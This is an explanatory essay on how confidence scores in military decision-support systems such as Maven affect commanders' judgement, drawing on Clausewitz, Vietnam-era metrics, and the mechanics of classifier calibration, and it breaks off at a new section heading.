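# How decision-support systems and confidence scores affect military commanders' judgement under uncertainty

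## Background: what these systems tell a commander

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, and early versions relied on intricate decision trees. A simple system uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn from data. They compare what a camera or radio receiver picks up with examples from their training, so their outputs are matters of degree. An object might resemble the missiles in the training data closely or only slightly. Many of these systems express the degree as a confidence score, a number or label that indicates how likely an output is to be correct.

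The best documented of these systems is Maven Smart System, an American platform from the software company Palantir that puts sensor feeds, AI detections and strike planning on one map. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations by region or function) uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO's own version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. Israel has Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what is publicly known about these two systems comes from journalists' investigations. Ukraine's Delta gathers reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground onto a shared digital map.

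Commanders have always had to act on incomplete and contradictory reports, a condition the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described as fog and friction. Software that attaches a figure to its outputs raises three questions. Can such figures reduce that uncertainty? Do they make commanders surer than the evidence warrants? And if the figures reach commanders at all, how do commanders use them in practice?

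### What the number is attached to

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the software by whether it describes and analyses, predicts, or prescribes. One product often does all of these, but the distinction matters to anyone reading a confidence score because each kind of output has to be checked differently. A description ("that vehicle is a tank") is already true or false, and someone can check it now. A prediction ("the brigade will cross the river within two days") can be checked only when the two days are up, and by then the commander's response may have changed what the brigade did. A recommendation ("strike it with artillery") is neither true nor false, and its results are hard to judge because the commander never learns what the other options would have led to.

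In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study it commissioned, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example of an output that combines a prediction with a recommendation. The system predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, then advises that long-range artillery is the best response. The 85% applies to the identification. The output does not give the odds that artillery is the right response, but a hurried reader could easily take the 85% to cover both.

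The wording of even a simple prediction affects what a commander can learn from it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a screen that reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one reporting that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where certain indicators had appeared. With the second version, a commander can see where the number came from and ask how many cases there were and whether this country resembles them.

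Most of the uses that Nadibaidze and colleagues could document by September 2024 were tactical or operational, serving units in combat or the headquarters directing them. Few details exist about use in setting strategy.

### From sensor to commander

Suppose a drone films a vehicle under trees behind the enemy's lines. A computer-vision model produces a label and a score, say "rocket launcher, 0.74". The score may not be a reliable probability, and it may not even appear on the first screen that people see. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a potential target appearing in a yellow box, with a label that human analysts then review and validate. It mentions no score. If the screen shows none, a launcher at 0.74 looks the same as one at 0.98. Detection software also normally hides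 anything that scores below a set threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a possible launcher at 0.49 would not appear at all.

The analyst accepts or rejects the label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this step in public in March 2026: "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). An accepted label has a human judgement behind it as well as a machine's output. How much that judgement adds depends on how carefully the analyst looked, which the record may not show. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept.", according to the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme, as cited in Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026).

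The next step is fusion, which combines the drone image with other sources such as a radio intercept, a radar track or yesterday's satellite picture. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, citing Manson. Such sources rarely express uncertainty on the same scale. The image has a decimal confidence score, the intercept perhaps a linguist's "probably", and the satellite picture a time stamp showing that it is a day old. Software can compute a combined score, or a person can write a summary. The map may also just show three icons close together, and the viewer infers that the sources agree.

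The vehicle is now a candidate target. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through an imaginary case from this point. Software gives the intelligence analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft or launchers with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only what is already in the area, and the software returns one with a larger blast radius. A military lawyer and the authorising commander weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater risk to civilians. The commander is deciding on a course of action (one candidate plan) with a casualty estimate, and the paper does not mention the confidence level from the analysts' list again.

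In real procedures, several groups of staff work between the decision-support system and the commander. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, intelligence staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Operations staff then validate the target by checking that it fits the commander's objectives, that it complies with international law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources are credible. A board chaired by the commander, or by a staff branch the commander delegates to, puts validated targets on a list. Staff then match targets to weapons and estimate side effects. The commander gives final approval to a prioritised list, which then serves as a formal order to engage. The commander hears about specific weapon options only "if required".

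The 0.74 has no obvious place on this route. In the doctrine, positive identification provides "reasonable certainty" that a target is a valid military objective. This standard is expressed in words, not as a number, and a staff officer filling in a form will probably record it as a yes or a no, or as a green mark on a briefing slide. Something similar may have happened when American staff began passing "points of interest" to Ukraine in 2022. According to Kraus, the packages often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus's list doesn't include a confidence figure, but it may be incomplete.

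The ICRC warns that one system may merge steps that separate people used to perform, leaving a human only to approve or refuse. Merging steps can also hide how their errors combine. If the identification, the location and the finding that no civilians are nearby are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time. A screen that showed only the 90% for the identification would considerably overstate the chance that all three are right.

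### Analysts, operators, staff officers and commanders

The analyst judges what an image or an intercept shows. The operator, who is often the same person, runs the software. The staff officer combines many of these judgements into a recommendation. The commander accepts or refuses it and is responsible for the result.

A commander and the soldiers who operate Maven may not see the same screen, because the system can restrict data and change its interface according to a user's role and clearance, as Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition*. Their training also differs. Instructors at an army training centre have been developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven's operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. The purpose is to help commanders make better-informed decisions faster, so commanders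 benefit indirectly, through the operators' training.

Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90% of the work of targeting. An experiment in which someone sits alone at a screen and decides whether an aircraft is hostile therefore represents an analyst's or operator's work reasonably well, but a general's rather badly. A general hears recommendations from people whose judgement they already know, can send them away with questions, and decides on far fewer cases than an analyst sees. Most experiments test people in the role of analyst or operator, while most claims about the benefits or dangers of these systems are about commanders.

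The number of people between sensor and commander may be shrinking. Probasco found that the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in a series of exercises, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people, while the earlier cell had used more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. With fewer people involved, there are fewer points at which a confidence score can be lost before it reaches the commander, but also fewer people to question it.

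### Calibration, overconfidence and reliance

Suppose a detector flags 100 vehicles along a front and gives each the score "tank, 80%". *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so the detector is well calibrated at that level if 80 of the 100 turn out to be tanks, although the scores don't show which 20 are not. If only 60 are tanks, the detector is overconfident. *Overconfidence* means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. The term also applies to a staff officer who is regularly "90% sure" where the enemy will attack and is right six times in ten.

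*Automation bias* is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst reports a vehicle as a tank because the system labels it "tank", even though the picture plainly shows a tractor. The ICRC expects this tendency to be particularly acute under pressure, when people have little time to cross-check (*Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, ICRC blog, 2024). *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure, rejecting or discounting an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. For example, a battery commander switches off a detector after one false alarm and goes back to spotters who miss more.

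*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do this, the analyst in the example would pass the 80 tanks and stop the 20 other vehicles. This differs from a moderate amount of trust because it depends on which labels the analyst accepts, not just how many. An analyst who accepted 80 of the 100 labels at random would, on average, pass 64 tanks and 16 other vehicles.

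### Trusting the machine, feeling sure, and deciding well

People who argue over whether confidence scores distort a commander's judgement often conflate effects that need to be measured separately. Suppose an officer thinks a bridge is 60% likely to be undefended, and the software then returns "undefended, 90%". The officer may trust the software more and check less next time, may become surer of the decision to cross, and may make a better or worse decision than they would have otherwise. Researchers can count how often people adopt the software's answer, ask them how sure they are, and score how often they are right, but a result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

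In one civilian study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants used software that advises on staffing. Among 16 participants who received advice without an explanation, those who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer pieces of advice (a rank correlation of −0.67). The sample is tiny, and the correlation does not show whether confident people ignored the advice or people who relied on it felt less confident. In another, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants classified items with different kinds of AI support and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 6. The kind of support made no detectable difference to those ratings (p = 0.59), but the ratings do not show whether it changed how often participants followed the AI or answered correctly.

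*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how respondents from the US Military Academy and the general public relied on advice. Respondents classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile before seeing a recommendation, so the researchers could compare each person's judgement before and after the advice. "High confidence" meant that respondents had read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". This is closer to a reputation than to a score, because it stays the same from one aircraft to the next, whereas the number beside a detection can change with every image.

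Greater confidence is not a fault if accuracy rises with it. If the officer at the bridge goes from being 60% sure and right 60% of the time to being 90% sure and right 90% of the time, the officer is more confident but not overconfident. If confidence rises to 90% but accuracy rises only to 75%, the officer is making better decisions than before but is also overconfident.

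## Clausewitz on fog and friction, and the case for data-driven certainty

Clausewitz (1780–1831), an officer who fought against Napoleon, left *On War* unfinished at his death, and his widow published it. *On War* first describes war in the abstract, where each side uses all the force it has, and then explains why real wars fall short of that, partly because of uncertainty. A commander fully knows only their own position and learns about the enemy's from unreliable reports. Each side therefore estimates the other's intentions from its character, measures and circumstances, reasoning by "the law of probability". Together with chance, this makes war "of all branches of human activity the most like a gambling game".

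### Information, friction and the commander's eye

In his short chapter on information, Clausewitz writes that much of what reaches a headquarters is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. He thinks contradictory reports are the lucky case, because the contradiction prompts someone to check. An inexperienced officer is in more trouble when one report supports the next and adds detail to it, until the picture looks complete and the officer acts on reports that turn out to be wrong. This applies directly to software that merges many sources.

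More information can also leave a commander less certain. News arrives piecemeal, and a correction is often too small to overturn a plan but large enough to cause hesitation. An officer might be 90% sure that the enemy's reserve is in the north, then get a report that is six times more likely to arrive if the reserve is in the south. By the rules of probability, the officer should now be only 60% sure that it is in the north. Reports reduce uncertainty on average if the recipient weighs them properly, but any single report may increase it.

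Clausewitz says a commander needs two qualities to act in these conditions. *Coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, is the rapid recognition of a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long study. Resolution is the courage to act on that recognition and take responsibility for it while doubts remain. For Clausewitz, people who already have sufficient reasons to act, "true or false", are not showing resolution, because they have no doubts to overcome. By this definition, a commander who has no doubts because they believe incorrect information on a screen may act boldly but is not showing resolution.

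His advice on bad information is less convincing. He writes that the commander should stand like a rock against alarming reports because his first conviction will prove right in the end. This may steady a commander who is prone to panic, but as a general rule it encourages overconfidence, since a commander who follows it will discount accurate reports along with false ones. Clausewitz also offers no evidence that first convictions usually prove right.

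Clausewitz uses *friction* to mean whatever separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he writes, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares it to a traveller who expects to end the day with two easy stages but finds no fresh horses, then hills, bad roads and darkness. An army can be delayed at many more points, because even a battalion consists of individuals, and the least important of them can hold it up. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. In the closing chapter of Book One, reproduced by Clausewitz Studies, he writes that only an army's habituation to war can reduce this friction.

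Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war", as The Bulwark's *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse* points out, but he did write that three quarters of the things on which action depends lie in a fog (*Nebel*) of uncertainty. An older English translation has "clouds" for *Nebel*, while the modern one that Elward (2010) quotes in *The Fog of War* has "fog". In the chapter on friction, fog is literal weather that hides the enemy, stops a battery from firing at the right moment and keeps a report from reaching the general.

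Clausewitz listed poor information as one source of a general friction, alongside danger, physical exertion and the resistance of the army itself. The stock phrase "fog and friction" suggests two separate problems, the first of them a shortage of information. Sensors can supply missing information, but they do much less for a frightened or exhausted commander, and the phrase makes that part of the problem easy to forget.

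### The case for a transparent battlefield

Some of Clausewitz's contemporaries already hoped to overcome uncertainty through calculation. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, describes one of them, the Prussian writer Dietrich von Bülow. In 1804, two years before Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt, Bülow claimed that success depended largely on the angle at which lines drawn from the two ends of an army's base met at the objective. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, he thought victory was about as certain as anyone could reasonably expect.

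The modern case had far better technology behind it. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, wanted to link satellites, radars, communications and precision weapons into what he called a system of systems. In his book *Lifting the Fog of War* he argued that this could give commanders an all-seeing view of the battlefield. Elward quotes the claim that the new revolution "challenges the hoary dictums about the fog and friction of war". Supporters called the goal *dominant battlespace knowledge*, which meant knowing far more than the enemy, and sooner, about everything that matters in the area of fighting. Watts collects similar promises from the same decade. Some officers expected future commanders to "see and understand everything on a battlefield", and a study by a Washington policy centre predicted that one side would have information of "near-perfect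 clarity and accuracy" and the other would have none.

Network-centric warfare, which Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out in 1998, proposed one grid of sensors to feed a shared picture, a second to carry the information, and a third to connect the weapons. Units that saw the same picture could coordinate without waiting for orders, and the whole force would decide faster than its opponent. The idea came from companies that had gained an advantage by linking their computers. It also seemed to fit recent experience. Elward reports that the quick, easy victory over Iraq in 1991 led several military leaders to suggest that Clausewitz was out of date.

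Claims for AI continue this line of thought. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, traces it from the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War through laser-guided and satellite-guided bombs to software that recognises targets. Kahn writes that AI appears to thin the fog by turning streams of sensor data into a "glass battlefield", but makes a more modest case for it. In Kahn's view, AI makes messy data usable and leaves people more time for higher-level choices, and the main risk is that people rely on it too heavily.

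Owens and his allies mostly promised to collect and share more information, while the present promise is software that sorts and interprets it. Such software is a sensible response, since the earlier approach could produce more material than any staff had time to read. The failure of the earlier promise therefore doesn't by itself show that the present one will fail.

### The replies

Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, answers the technologists by identifying eight sources of friction in Clausewitz: danger, physical exertion, imperfect information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on force, unpredictable interaction with the enemy, and mismatches between ends and means. Better sensors directly address imperfect information but affect most of the others only indirectly.

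Watts also judges that the winning side in 1991 met about as much friction as the Germans did when they overran France in 1940, despite half a century of new technology. This is suggestive, but friction has no agreed unit, and Watts offers only candidates, such as the time a force needs to complete a cycle of decisions. His analogy with economics is stronger. Central planners cannot gather all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people and changes while officials are collecting it. A headquarters faces a similar problem in gathering knowledge from its own companies and platoons.

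Watts concedes, though, that technology may shift the balance of friction in one side's favour, and he thinks this matters more than whether total friction falls. Owens could have accepted that. Their main disagreement is over whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough for planners to ignore.

H. R. McMaster, an army officer who had led a cavalry troop in the 1991 war, criticised that planning assumption in *Crack in the Foundation* (2003). He argued that American plans for future forces took near-certainty for granted and treated the enemy as a set of targets instead of an opponent who adapts. An army that expects to find every enemy first can use lighter armour and keep smaller reserves, but it then has little to fall back on when it meets an enemy it did not find. The 2003 invasion of Iraq provided evidence for both sides. American forces won the conventional campaign quickly, but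 Watts noted in 2004 that, more than a year later, it was far from clear that the United States would get the stable Iraq it had fought for.

More recent writers have extended the dispute to AI. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, expects AI to thicken the fog. Hughes, who flew A-10 attack aircraft in combat, observes that each improvement in the cockpit led the air force to ask more of the pilot, so the workload never fell for long. He expects AI to have the same effect, and to cause confusion when machines infer human intentions from statistical patterns. In a RAND Corporation wargame that he describes, human players withdrew forces to calm a crisis, but the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as a tactical advantage to pursue. Faster weapons also leave less time to resolve an ambiguous warning.

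The point about workload seems the most durable of these, because it depends on how armed forces behave and not on the limits of one generation of software. The point about intentions is weaker than it was in 2020, because language models can now discuss why an opponent might withdraw, although listing possible motives falls far short of identifying the actual one.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) starts from the American pilot John Boyd's description of decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd put most weight on orientation, the mixture of culture, experience and new information through which people make sense of what they observe, although popular versions of the loop stress speed. Johnson argues that machines lack this context and that their predictions deteriorate when data are sparse, biased or manipulated.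 War is also non-linear (small causes can have disproportionately large effects), so a small error in the inputs can ruin a forecast.

Fog and friction make prediction hard for anyone. Johnson admits that human decisions in such conditions are far from perfect and claims only that people have "a sporting chance". To show that people do better than machines, he would need to compare the two on the same decisions, which cannot be done with theory alone.

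Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay avoid this difficulty in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) by separating prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement about what outcomes are worth. As machine learning makes prediction easier, the good data and human judgement used with it become more valuable. AI should therefore do well where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want, as in much of logistics, and badly where data are poor and goals are contested, as in much of strategy.

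Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, also takes a position between the camps in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He wants AI in military planning because it is fast, but warns against treating its output as a calculation of who will win. As evidence in favour of using numbers, he cites Christopher Lawrence, who studied a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 and found force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates useful for understanding outcomes. Clausewitz himself called superior numbers the most common element in victory.

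Such figures describe what tends to happen across many battles, but a commander cannot tell from the database whether the battle at hand resembles the others. A 1988 publication of the US Congress, discussing a mathematical model of combat, stated that no such model could predict a real conflict, because leadership, morale and tactical skill affect the result and nobody can quantify them.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

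The two camps are often arguing about different things, because "uncertainty" covers at least four: missing facts, the enemy's choices and deceptions, chance in carrying out a plan, and unclear aims. Asking whether more data reduces the uncertainty, and whether a probability can express what is left, helps to separate them.

The technologists' case is strongest when the uncertainty comes from **missing facts**. Another look can help settle whether there is a tank battalion in the wood, and probability works well for this kind of question. Suppose a commander starts at 50%, and each source is right 80% of the time. One report of a battalion raises the probability to 80%, a second independent report raises it to 94%, and a third to over 98%. But if the second and third sources merely repeated the first, the probability is still 80%. This example illustrates Clausewitz's warning about reports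 that confirm one another. A picture fused from dozens of feeds can therefore be much less certain than it looks, unless someone has tracked which feeds depend on the same original observation.

**Enemy choice** is a different kind of uncertainty because an opponent may not yet have decided where to attack, which leaves sensors nothing to detect. Data still narrow the possibilities, since an attack needs fuel, ammunition and bridging equipment, which are hard to hide. Before February 2022, American intelligence agencies watched Russia's forces gather and correctly warned of an invasion of Ukraine. Forecasts of how fiercely Ukrainians would resist were much less accurate. Analysts could count the vehicles on the border in satellite images, but nobody had a comparable measure of the will to fight.

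The enemy can also respond to the forecast. For example, a defender may be able to cover only one of two equally valuable river crossings. In past records, the attacker chose the northern one 70% of the time, so the defender always covers the north. An attacker who notices will go south, and the 70% figure no longer predicts the attack. If both sides keep learning, the attacker's best policy is to pick a crossing at random, and then no amount of past data will help the defender predict the crossing better than a coin toss would. A probability can still describe the situation, but only until one side visibly acts on it.

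More data can do harm when an enemy is using deception. Hughes recalls that researchers used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, and a few daubs of paint to make an algorithm label a toy turtle a rifle. An enemy could use such tricks to hide a target or to make something harmless look like one. Ten more images of the same decoy from the same kind of camera may only raise the software's confidence score for the wrong answer. Calibration measured on unaltered images may also not hold for images an enemy has altered.

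**Chance in execution** covers the breakdowns, wrong turns and storms that make up most of what Clausewitz calls friction. Probability suits these events well where an army keeps records. If each of ten convoys has a 95% chance of arriving on time, and their delays are independent, all ten will do so about 60% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because the same rain slows every convoy. Weather forecasts and vehicle tracking can improve such estimates and warn a commander early, but they cannot remove the remaining chance. *‘Shadows of Uncertainty’* (2010) stresses in its account of Clausewitz that chance can also open opportunities for an alert commander to exploit.

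Technology both reduces this kind of uncertainty and adds to it. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) argues that new sensors and networks appear to reduce some friction while amplifying other kinds and possibly creating new ones. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire*, which Schrage (2001) reviewed together with Owens's book in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, explains one such case, in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of the radar aircraft controlling the area had been in contact with both the fighters and the helicopters. The force had the information that would have prevented the shooting, but the pilots who fired did not have it.

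**Unclear aims** fail both tests. Clausewitz writes that the first and most important judgement a statesman and general must make is what kind of war they are entering. A government cannot learn from sensors whether it is fighting to destroy an enemy, to improve its bargaining position or to build a new state. Data can show whether a campaign is approaching a chosen goal, but "a 70% chance of success" is meaningless until somebody defines success, and two officers may accept the figure while picturing different outcomes.

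### Does a percentage already admit the doubt?

A defender of confidence scores could reasonably reply to much of this that Clausewitz criticized people who claimed certainty, whereas a score of 80% openly allows for error. By this argument, the score is more Clausewitzian than a plain tank symbol on a map. Clausewitz lends support to this view when he tells officers to let the law of probability guide them, but he also writes that "the mathematical" finds no sure basis in war. Bruce Fleming observes, according to the summary of his essay in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Fog of Quotation*, that Clausewitz can be used to justify almost any point of view.

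A defender of numerical estimates can also argue that a commander who refuses to name odds still acts as if some odds were right. Sending the reserve north, for example, makes sense only if an attack there is likely enough to justify the risk elsewhere. Writing the figure down at least lets others question it and later check how often such figures were right.

But a single figure cannot show how much evidence supports it. A 50% forecast may rest on thousands of tosses of a fair coin, or on almost nothing if it is for a first battle against an unfamiliar army. A commander should treat such thin evidence as a reason to scout further or keep more troops in reserve. In one modern reading of Clausewitz, which the blog Chicago Boyz quotes, the information on both sides is uncertain, and the degree of uncertainty is itself hard to quantify.

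A confidence score also divides probability only among the possibilities its designers included. Software that can label a vehicle only as a tank, truck or tractor may give those labels 80%, 15% and 5%, leaving no probability for an inflatable decoy. The case for data-driven certainty therefore holds where the possibilities are known and records exist, as with many missing facts and routine breakdowns. It is weaker against an enemy who is trying something new, and it does not address unclear aims.

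### Vietnam: body counts and graded hamlets

Gallitelli repeats an apocryphal story that in 1967 Pentagon officials fed a computer all their figures on ships, tanks, helicopters and ammunition to calculate when the United States would win in Vietnam. After a weekend of calculation, the result was that it had won in 1965. The real effort to measure the war was more serious, and it is probably the best historical test of what happens when figures are reported up a chain of command.

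Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, brought methods of planning and analysis from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon. They suited budgets, where analysts could compare the cost of two programmes with the same purpose. In Vietnam, they had no equivalent way to judge progress. The war had no stable front line, so captured territory was a poor measure, and commanders counted enemy dead instead. This count matched a strategy of attrition, which aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, could replace them.

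Field units supplied the body counts, and their superiors judged them partly on those numbers. Gallitelli describes units that deliberately exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please those above them. Headquarters then added the counts together, and the total looked more reliable than the hopeful guesses behind it. In a later survey of American commanders by Douglas Kinnard, himself a general, only 2% considered the body count an effective measure of success. Hindsight about an unsuccessful war may have made them more critical, but 2% is still very low.

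Even from an accurate count of enemy dead, Washington would not have learned how many more soldiers the enemy was willing to lose. Watts gives the example of Ho Chi Minh, who reckoned in the 1940s that his side could lose ten soldiers for each French one and still win. Of the four kinds of uncertainty, the body count addressed a missing fact, and did so badly. The war depended more on the enemy's choices, and on whether killing soldiers could produce a South Vietnamese state able to defend itself.

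The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was meant to measure something closer to that aim. Each month American district advisers rated the hamlets in their area on 18 indicators of security and development. The ratings gave each hamlet a grade from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. There were roughly 12,000 hamlets in some 250 districts, so an average adviser had about 50 to grade. Many were hard to visit, and advisers usually depended on interpreters and local officials. A computer combined the grades into a national figure, the share of the population living in "relatively secure" places. That category included the C hamlets, where some Viet Cong activity continued.

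In late 1967 the figure stood at about two thirds. At the end of January 1968 communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The hamlet grades may still have been right. A quiet hamlet could be one the government controlled, or one the Viet Cong had chosen to leave alone while they prepared to attack elsewhere, and the percentage did not show which. By the time it reached Washington, it also no longer included the adviser's doubts about particular places.

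Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the Vietnam War's statistics, argued in *War Without Fronts* (1985) that the trends were useful even where the absolute numbers were poor. For example, if every unit inflates its count by a third every month, a doubling in the reported figure still reflects a real doubling. But if units inflate more when headquarters demands progress, the reported figure can rise without any real change. Pentagon analysts also used the statistics to challenge official optimism. They found that communist forces started most of the fighting and could therefore regulate their own losses, so attrition was unlikely to work however many soldiers the Americans sent. These analysts thought the problem was that leaders preferred the encouraging totals.

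A revised version of the hamlet system was designed to rely less on the advisers' judgement. They answered more factual questions, and an algorithm calculated a continuous score for each hamlet, then rounded it to a grade. American planners used the grades in choosing where to bomb, and struck lower-graded hamlets more heavily. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could receive different grades if they fell on either side of a rounding threshold. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared such hamlets to estimate the effects of the bombing, and found that it increased the insurgents' military and political activity. The rounded grades had hidden from the planners how similar the scores of a bombed hamlet and a spared one could be.

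## What a confidence score measures, and when it misleads

The revised hamlet system calculated a score from the advisers' answers and then rounded it to a grade. An image classifier, such as software that labels vehicles in drone pictures, also works in two stages. It computes a raw number for each possible label, and a formula turns those numbers into percentages. The percentages look like the odds that each label is correct. Sometimes they are accurate, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

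### How a classifier produces its score

Suppose a classifier labels images as tank, truck or tractor. For each image, it outputs one number per label, called a logit, which is higher for labels that fit the image better. The *softmax* function converts the logits into shares that add up to 100%. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all three.

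| Label | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Share | Share after halving the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Truck | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Tractor | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% | 14.0% |

The largest share, 84.4%, becomes the confidence score for "tank". Some detectors score each label separately, so their scores need not add up to 100%, but they also convert raw outputs to values between 0 and 1.

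Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. If all three were lower by three, at 1, −1 and −2, the tank would still get 84.4%. So an object that matches every label badly can get the same score as a tank in plain view, if "tank" is the best match by the same margins.

Training can also inflate the score. Developers train a classifier by adjusting it to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the share it gives to the correct label. A share of 84% gives a penalty of about 0.17, and a share of 99% gives about 0.01. Once the classifier labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training reduces the penalty mainly by pushing the shares closer to 100%. These high scores match its accuracy on the training images, but it makes more mistakes on new images and gives those mistakes the same high scores.

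Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a large network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but its penalty for giving the correct labels low probability rose. The network's confidence scores became a less accurate measure of how often it was right, even though it chose the correct label more often.

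### Checking scores against outcomes

To check whether outputs with a confidence score of 84% are right 84% of the time, testers need images whose true labels they know. They sort the classifier's outputs into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculate how often the outputs in each bin were right. A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points lie along the diagonal if the classifier is well calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident.

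*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, testers take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, ignoring its sign, and multiply it by the bin's share of all cases. Then they add up the results. Imagine 100 detections in three bins:

- 50 have a mean confidence of 95%, and 40 of them (80%) are right. The gap is 15 points, and half the cases are here, so the bin contributes 7.5 points.
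- 30 have a mean confidence of 75%, and 21 of them (70%) are right. This bin contributes 1.5 points.
- 20 have a mean confidence of 55%, and 11 of them (55%) are right. This bin contributes nothing.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 9 percentage points, or 0.09. This single figure doesn't show that most of the error comes from the highest-confidence bin, which people are most likely to act on.

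When testers check calibration by grouping detections with similar scores into bins, errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a system gives equal numbers of tanks and trucks a score of 80%. If its labels are right 65% of the time for tanks and 95% for trucks, the bin averages 80% and looks perfectly calibrated. The result also depends on how testers draw the bins, and it is unreliable when the test set is small. With 100 verified detections scored at 90%, chance alone can easily move the observed accuracy by six points in either direction, and with 20 it can move it by 13. Armies will often have closer to 20, because few people go back to check what a distant vehicle really was.

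A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 1% of the vehicles in a region are launchers, software that gives every vehicle a 1% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but no help in finding them. For this reason, many researchers also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower Brier score is better. To do well, a system has to give higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and its average probability has to be close to the share of answers it gets right.

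Guo and colleagues compared a small network of a 1998 design with a much larger modern one on CIFAR-100. The modern network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 17%, compared with about 5% for the older one.

Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the shares more even. The last column of the table shows that a temperature of 2 cuts the tank's score from 84.4% to 62.9%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes the same mistakes as before, but with lower scores. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest penalty on a set of labelled images kept back from training. For the large network, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

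An overconfident classifier is often easy to correct, provided the images used to correct it resemble those it will later classify. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution, which an army can rarely count on in war.

### When conditions change

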